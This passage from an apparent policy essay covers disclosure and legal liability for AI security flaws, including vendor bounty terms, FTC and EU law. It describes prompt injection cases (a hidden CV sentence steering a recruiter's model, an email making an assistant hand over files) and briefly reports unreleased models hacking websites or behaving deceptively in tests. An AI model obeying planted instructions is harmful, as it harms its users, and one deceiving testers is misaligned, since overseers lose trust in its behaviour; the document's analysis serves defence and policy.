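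Many vendors that accept AI flaws have extended their existing programmes, as the workshop recommended. Of the 33 that publish rewards for AI flaws, 20 use the same scale as for other flaws. Nine pay more for AI flaws than for most traditional flaws of comparable severity, and four pay less. Another eight vendors send AI problems to a separate channel that pays nothing. OpenAI was one of them because, it said, model safety issues are not individual bugs that it can fix directly.

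A vendor's policy does not show what happens to a report. The policy of Cursor, which makes a programming tool, does not mention AI flaws, yet the company has patched a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code. By contrast, Piao and colleagues mention an earlier case in which researchers told several makers of commercial language software about a weakness, received little response, and found that most had not fixed it at the time. Ten vendors run private programmes whose terms outsiders can't see. A fair comparison of vendors would require data on how many AI reports each one receives, how many it rejects and how long repairs take.

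CVE records leave out rejected reports and flaws that vendors fix quietly. Cattell and colleagues note that entries for online services are rare, partly because users can't see which version they are using and outsiders can't reproduce a flaw once the vendor has fixed it.

### Whether to keep a flaw secret when no patch is coming

Musser and colleagues report in an endnote that participants disagreed about disclosing flaws that nobody can patch. One argued that publishing such a flaw makes attacks more likely, so more secrecy might be better for society. Another replied that secrecy is worthwhile mainly because it encourages vendors to produce good patches, and that if no patch is coming, it only prevents users from taking precautions.

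Each argument is right about a different kind of information. The recruiter in the previous section uses a language model that might obey a sentence hidden in a CV. This general weakness of language models is already public, so keeping quiet about it would stop few attackers, and a recruiter who knows about it can have a person check the scores. But if a researcher found a sentence that gets any candidate through a specific product, publishing it would immediately help dishonest applicants, and the recruiter could take the same precautions without seeing it.

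A sensible default is therefore to tell deployers that the weakness exists, what it can do and how to limit the damage, while withholding the working attack. The GitLab record does roughly this, giving the affected versions and the consequence but not the text an attacker would use. The organisers of the Gray Swan competition also withheld most of the attacks.

This default does not settle every case. Sometimes a general description is enough for an attacker to work out the rest. Openness also helps only people who can act on it, and a job applicant scored by the system usually can't. Secrecy is also a problem because a vendor without a patch can always ask for more time. Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* proposes a coordination centre that would set the period before publication and consider requests to extend it. The centre would be most useful for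 flaws that affect several companies' models, because publishing too early exposes all of them.

There is little direct evidence on how often publication leads to attacks. The security company Expel examined more than 1,250 CVE entries from 50 AI vendors and found evidence of exploitation for 4.2 percent. The figure excludes undetected attacks, and most of the entries are probably ordinary software flaws with patches, so it provides little evidence about the cases that divided the workshop.

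### Reporting flaws that are not security flaws

The vendors' exclusions leave many problems without a reporting channel. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation account for 41 percent of the AI incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to vendors, but only 5 percent of vendors accept reports about them. The press covers such incidents more readily than technical flaws, which may inflate the 41 percent figure. The gap is still wide, and several researchers have proposed closing it by extending disclosure beyond security.

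Cattell and colleagues call their version coordinated flaw disclosure. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design. The vendor would state that intent and scope in a model card, a document that describes a model's purpose and known problems. For example, users expect a spam filter to miss some messages, so one missed message would not be worth reporting, but an easy method of getting any message through would be. If the vendor rejected a report, an independent panel could examine the evidence, including confidential data, and overrule the vendor. Software would automatically check whether the behaviour occurs and whether it returns in later models.

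The panel addresses a weakness in current practice, since a vendor is often the only party able to confirm a flaw and has an interest in denying it. The model card is a less reliable safeguard because the vendor writes it and could avoid many complaints by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues include a sample statement that a model has no protections and that prompt injection is out of scope. Buyers who read such a statement at least learn about a flaw that the vendor does not intend to fix.

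Longpre and Appel summarise a proposal from 34 authors that focuses on getting reports of AI flaws to the right people. It includes a standard report form with figures for how often a bad output occurs, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a coordination centre that would pass each report to every company the flaw affects.

Musser and colleagues, by contrast, saw no need for a separate set of processes. Several workshop participants did think, though, that AI vulnerabilities are more like algorithmic bias than software flaws, and the report mentions earlier reward programmes for finding bias. Bieringer and colleagues reject the workshop's position and say that adapting existing processes is "doomed to fail". They argue that outsiders often can't verify a flaw without confidential models or data, and that many attacks work on models in general rather than on one product.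 Both points are fair, but EchoLeak and the GitLab case show that the conclusion is too strong. Existing processes can handle an AI flaw that causes a clear security breach in a named product. They have much more trouble with a biased or harmful answer, or with a weakness that many models share.

### Which organisations share information in 2026

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Eight involve some coordination with other organisations, and three allow anonymous reports. The forms range from 7 to 53 fields, so a researcher who finds a flaw affecting several companies may have to describe it differently for each. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with rival companies whose models may well have the same flaw.

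Several of the 12 systems belong to bodies that collect or pass on reports about any company's products. These bodies include CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE, which already coordinate work on ordinary software flaws and have begun to include AI. MITRE also has an initiative for sharing AI security incidents, and Bieringer and colleagues know of no other with that specific focus. The AI Incident Database and an OECD monitor cover harm from AI more broadly.

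FLARE-AI is a free tool that turns a single description of a flaw into a standard report and can send it to the developers, coordinators and databases the reporter chooses. Longpre and colleagues designed it after consulting 49 experts, and several receiving organisations have committed to taking part. Although it accepts every kind of flaw, it connects existing channels rather than replacing them, which is close to what the workshop wanted. Its effect on the number of reports and on vendors' response times is still unknown.

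It also relies on someone choosing to send a report, whereas the workshop's participants wanted organisations to have a place to share information about attacks regularly and in confidence. Other industries have information sharing and analysis centres for this purpose. Rootshell (2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks called for one devoted to AI in January 2026, in line with the White House's AI Action Plan. The centre was still a proposal then, more than three years after the workshop.

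## Statutes and court cases: who is liable for an insecure AI system

Vendors have a stronger reason to fix flaws if leaving them open could cost them money in court. In 2023 the United States had no comprehensive AI statute, and Musser and colleagues did not expect one soon. They argued that existing law covers AI security, though courts and regulators had not fully clarified how. The areas of law they listed include criminal law, privacy, civil rights, government procurement, contract, negligence, product liability and the rules on what listed companies must tell investors.

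The 2023 CSET and Stanford report recommended extending cybersecurity law to AI rather than regulating AI security separately. The report acknowledges that US cybersecurity law is a patchwork. Statutes and executive orders set requirements for health data, financial information, critical infrastructure and the software that the federal government buys, but most companies have no clear statutory duty to be secure. Extending this law to AI would therefore do little for a customer outside the regulated sectors.

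### The obstacles to suing a vendor

Such a customer has to rely mainly on the common law, the rules judges have developed case by case. Musser and colleagues write that almost no case produces a clear ruling on liability for a security failing, and they attribute this to several legal doctrines.

In a negligence claim, the customer must show that the vendor owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable vendor would, and thereby caused the loss. Courts often hesitate to hold a company responsible for a stranger's crime. If a court does find a duty, it still needs a standard of reasonable care, and *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that the industry had no established practice for protecting against adversarial examples. The paper describes a hypothetical consumer drone that injures someone after its image recognition fails.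 The manufacturer took the model from academic researchers, converted it for a different programming library and ran it on a commercial cloud service, so it is hard to establish which component failed. Guidelines and attack tests published since then give courts more basis for judging reasonable care, but none defines what the law requires.

The economic loss rule often bars negligence claims for purely financial harm. A person hit by a drone can sue for the injury, but a company that loses only money must usually rely on its contract. The rule exists because businesses can agree in advance who bears a financial risk, and because one mistake could otherwise expose a company to claims from an almost unlimited number of people. The exceptions vary by state.

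Contracts usually favour the vendor. Under US law, a sale of goods carries implied warranties, such as one that the product is fit for its ordinary purpose, but sellers can disclaim them. Software companies commonly sell their products "as is" and cap the damages they will pay.

To sue in federal court, a claimant must also have standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. This is a particular problem for people whose private records an attacker has extracted from a model but not yet misused. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm is not enough by itself to support a claim for damages.

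### An invented example: the fraud filter

Suppose a payments company pays a vendor $120,000 a year for an AI filter that blocks fraudulent transactions. Criminals send small test payments, learn which patterns the filter accepts, and disguise their transactions to match. The company loses $2 million. Its contract with the vendor disclaims all implied warranties and caps damages at one year's fees.

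The company has standing, because $2 million is a concrete loss, but its negligence claim would probably still fail. It would have to persuade a court that the vendor had a duty to protect it from these criminals, and that a reasonable vendor would have built a more resistant filter. Even if it did, the economic loss rule would probably bar the claim, because nobody was hurt and no property was damaged.

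Product liability has the advantage that the company may not need to prove carelessness, only that a defective product caused the harm. But courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product, and Siva Kumar and colleagues note that they have generally not held software vendors liable on this basis for traditional attacks. In May 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida ruled in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, that a chatbot app could be a product where the claim concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. That was an early ruling by one trial court, and it concerned a death, whereas the payments company would still face the economic loss rule, which also applies to product liability.

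The company's remaining claim is under the contract. If the vendor promised nothing about performance, it owes nothing. If it promised, for example, to block 95 percent of disguised payments and the filter fell short, the company can recover up to the contract's cap of $120,000, or 6 percent of its loss. If a lawsuit costs more than that, the company will lose money even if it wins. Some states do not enforce such caps in cases of fraud or gross negligence, so the company's best hope may be evidence that the vendor lied about the filter.

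The cap also weakens the vendor's incentive to improve the product. A defence that cost $300,000 and prevented the whole loss would be well worth building, but the vendor's liability to this customer is only $120,000. But unlimited liability might make the filter unaffordable. If the chance of such an attack were 6 percent a year, the expected damages would equal the entire fee, so the vendor would have to charge much more or stop selling to companies with large sums at risk. A customer can try to negotiate a higher cap for a higher fee, though a small one may have little bargaining power.

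### The Federal Trade Commission and other regulators

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without overcoming these obstacles. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC maintains that failing to protect customer information with "reasonable" security can be unfair, and it has brought many cases over lost consumer data.

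Musser and colleagues knew of no FTC case that applied this reasoning directly to a vulnerable AI system, but thought one was easy to imagine. A shop might connect a chatbot to its customer records without limiting what the chatbot can retrieve, and a stranger might then use prompt injection to extract those records. The shop could hardly claim to be surprised, because the weakness is common to language models and widely known. The difficulty of patching models would also be a weak defence, since the shop could have restricted the chatbot's access.

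Overstated claims are easier to challenge. In December 2024 the FTC announced a settlement with IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, over several marketing claims. One was that a photo or video of a face could not trick its technology, and the FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this. Musser and colleagues had predicted a similar case, in which a company advertises robustness its model may not have. The FTC only had to decide whether the company could support its claims, not how secure facial recognition should be.

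The FTC's authority to treat poor security as an unfair practice is less certain. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), which followed repeated break-ins to a hotel company's computer systems, a federal appeals court held in essence that this authority covers cybersecurity. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court assumed this without deciding it, then threw out the FTC's order because a command to have reasonable security was too vague to enforce. That objection could be even more serious for AI, where the meaning of "reasonable" is less settled. In *West Virginia v. EPA*, decided days before the workshop, the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to make rules on certain questions of major economic importance. Musser and colleagues thought the same reasoning might also limit enforcement. That threat seems smaller, because a case against one company does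 not regulate an entire industry. None of the three decisions casts much doubt on the FTC's authority to bring deception cases.

In October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for information about potential consumer protection violations, an agency spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands run to more than 50 pages each and cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The marketing materials would help the agency compare what the companies promised with what happened. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, and that Anthropic told investors the investigation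 could bring significant costs and lead to changes in its models' design.

The subpoenas do not show that either company broke the law. The incidents behind them also differ from those the workshop discussed. Unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in testing, so AI was often the attacker rather than the target. In a separate lawsuit, state attorneys general allege that OpenAI misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. That case also rests on general consumer protection law, which supports the view that regulators can act against AI companies without a new statute.

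Workshop participants wanted regulators to explain their rules before enforcing them, and Musser and colleagues asked agencies to set out concretely how AI security fits their authority and to define minimum standards. A 2019 executive order had already told federal agencies to document their authority over AI, but many had declined or given superficial answers. Dempsey pointed out that agencies including New York's Department of Financial Services had already explained how discrimination law applies to AI, and urged them to do the same for security.

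In October 2024, the New York Department of Financial Services sent banks and insurers a letter explaining how its existing cybersecurity regulation applies to risks from AI, including attackers' use of deepfakes. The letter added no new requirements. The report had requested this type of clarification, though the letter came from a state regulator and covered one industry. Federal work has leaned more towards voluntary advice. The National Institute of Standards and Technology published a detailed taxonomy of attacks and defences in 2024 and revised it in 2025, but it does not set a minimum standard and companies are not required to follow it.

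### Whether fooling a model is a crime

Attackers can also be liable. Two provisions of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking statute, matter most here. One prohibits obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. The other prohibits intentionally causing unauthorised damage by knowingly sending a program, information, code or command. Damage includes any impairment to the "integrity or availability" of a system or its data.

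Many attacks on AI don't require a break-in. The criminals in the fraud example only sent payments, which the filter was meant to receive. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) applied both provisions to common attacks, usually assuming that the attacker was a legitimate user of a paid service. The access column below uses the narrow reading of the statute that some appeals courts had adopted by 2020.

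| Attack | What the attacker does | Breaches the access provision? | Breaches the damage provision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input to get the desired answer | No | No |
| Model inversion or membership inference | Infers private training data from the model's answers | No | No |
| Model stealing | Rebuilds the model from its answers | No | No |
| Reprogramming | Uses special queries to make the model do an unintended task | No | Yes |
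| Poisoning | Corrupts the training data | No | Yes |
| Supply chain attack | Tampers with a model before users download it | Yes | Possibly |
| Ordinary software exploit | Uses a bug in the surrounding software | Yes | Yes |

Other courts read the access provision more broadly and treated a breach of a website's terms of service as exceeding authorised access. On that reading, model stealing might be a federal crime, because many terms of service prohibit reverse engineering. The Supreme Court largely rejected this approach in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which concerned a police officer who had searched a police database to sell the information. The Court held that people do not exceed authorised access by misusing information they are entitled to access. It left open whether contracts and policies can limit access, or only technical barriers. Siva Kumar and colleagues had predicted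 a narrow ruling and favoured one, arguing that it would push companies towards technical defences.

The damage provision is also uncertain. In 2018, Siva Kumar, Albert and their co-authors suggested that stickers on a stop sign might count as code that damages a self-driving car. Two years later, Siva Kumar and Albert, with different co-authors, concluded that evasion causes no damage because it only tricks the system into giving a wrong answer. The later view seems closer to the ordinary meaning of damage, but it is hard to see why reprogramming should be different, since it too consists of queries and leaves the model unchanged. Security specialists such as Dempsey and Grotto count a wrong answer as a loss of integrity, and a prosecutor could argue that the statute uses "integrity" in the same way.

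Whether prompt injection counts as unauthorised access could depend on the attack. An applicant who hides an instruction in a CV sends a document the recruiter requested, which resembles evasion. An outsider who uses an email to make a company's AI assistant hand over files, as in the EchoLeak flaw, obtains information they had no right to see. A court might treat this as unauthorised access even though the company's own assistant retrieved the files. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) still describes the CFAA's application to attacks on AI as a significant open question.

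Musser and colleagues nevertheless advised against creating a crime of AI hacking, for good reasons. If someone put tape on a stop sign and a self-driving car misread it and hurt a bystander, prosecutors might struggle to use the CFAA but could charge the person with a form of endangerment. Wire fraud law would probably cover many attacks that cause financial loss, including the one on the payments company. A new offence could also be too broad. A law against deliberately deceiving an AI system might cover a protester who wears patterned glasses to avoid facial recognition.

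Honest researchers would be at risk too, and they are more likely than criminals to read and obey such a law. In May 2022 the Justice Department told its lawyers to decline CFAA prosecutions for good-faith security research. The policy helps, but the department can withdraw it, and it does not bind state prosecutors. Companies can still sue researchers for breach of contract or under the CFAA, which has no exemption for research. The policy also covers testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability", which may not include tests for bias or harmful output. Researchers who want firmer protection must often depend on the safe-harbour terms in a vendor's disclosure policy.

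### The case for liability legislation

The workshop's participants also declined to call for comprehensive legislation on liability, because they thought the law was too undeveloped for them to tell whether it needed major changes. Dempsey added that it was unclear what an AI security law would contain or how it would differ from general cybersecurity law.

This reasoning is less convincing than the argument against a new crime. Prosecutors have other laws for the stop-sign attacker, but the payments company has no good alternative to its contract. Waiting also makes sense only if courts are likely to develop the law in the meantime. Musser and colleagues themselves say the near absence of rulings on the merits has stunted the development of security standards. If courts rarely rule on the merits, another decade of litigation may not make the law much clearer.

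The Biden administration took a different view in its National Cybersecurity Strategy, published in March 2023, a month before the report. It called on Congress to make software companies liable when they fail to take reasonable precautions, to stop vendors with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract, and to provide a safe harbour for companies that develop software securely. Congress had not passed such a law when the administration left office in January 2025. The proposal covered software generally, so supporting it would have been consistent with the report's approach of treating AI security as part of cybersecurity.

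In a January 2024 Lawfare article, Dempsey set out how such a law might work. It would define a minimum standard by listing specific product flaws that vendors should avoid, and protect vendors that follow recognised secure development practices from liability for subtler flaws. Parts of this would suit AI well, because a court could easily decide whether a vendor had left an AI assistant with a default password or unrestricted access to email. The court would find it much harder to decide how often a model may obey a planted instruction, since no model in the Gray Swan competition resisted every attack.

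Opponents of liability can fairly say that a vendor should not pay for every success by a determined criminal, and that uncertain standards favour large companies with large legal budgets. These are good reasons to reject strict liability for every successful attack, but weaker reasons to reject a limited rule that a vendor cannot use a contractual cap when it has ignored a well-known, inexpensive safeguard. In the fraud example, such a safeguard might be a limit on how many test payments one account can send. The company could recover its loss if the vendor had omitted that limit, while a vendor that had taken sensible precautions would keep its cap.

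### The European Union's legislation

The European Union has passed a liability law that mainly protects injured people rather than businesses that lose money. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary. A claimant must prove that a defective product caused the damage, but does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take cybersecurity requirements into account.

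Suppose the tape on the stop sign causes a crash that injures a passenger in Europe. If the car is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, the manufacturer is liable even though a vandal put the tape there, and it cannot limit that liability by contract. The passenger can also sue the company that supplied a defective model, and the two companies can divide the costs between themselves, which removes much of the difficulty in the drone example. When a case is too technically complex for the passenger to prove fully, a court must presume that a defect existed, or that it caused the injury, if the passenger shows that this is likely. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption. It can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, but researchers demonstrated the stop-sign attack in 2018.

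Manufacturers can usually avoid liability for defects that arise after sale, but not when the defect comes from software they still control or from a missing security update. A vendor that can retrain an AI model remotely therefore stays responsible for much longer than the maker of a product without software. A newer and safer model does not by itself make the old one defective.

None of this would help the payments company, because only natural persons can claim and financial loss alone does not count as damage. Privacy violations and discrimination do not count either, and remain subject to other laws. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes a similar gap for AI agents, in which JPMorgan's clients bear the losses its agent causes and the directive does not cover lost money. National parliaments must also turn the directive into domestic law. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government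 had not put a bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

Other EU laws regulate security directly. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, starting on 11 September 2026, and to give authorities an early warning within 24 hours. Participants in the workshop had hoped that companies would share such information voluntarily. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attacks, including poisoned data and adversarial examples. This requirement was originally due to apply to many systems from August 2026, but *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers have since weakened the Act and delayed a core part of it. The delay may also affect lawsuits, because under the new directive a court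 presumes a product defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question.

The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. But rules on how to build a system do not by themselves compensate anyone it harms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. That framework concerns harm done by an AI attacker, so it would not help a customer whose AI system was the target.
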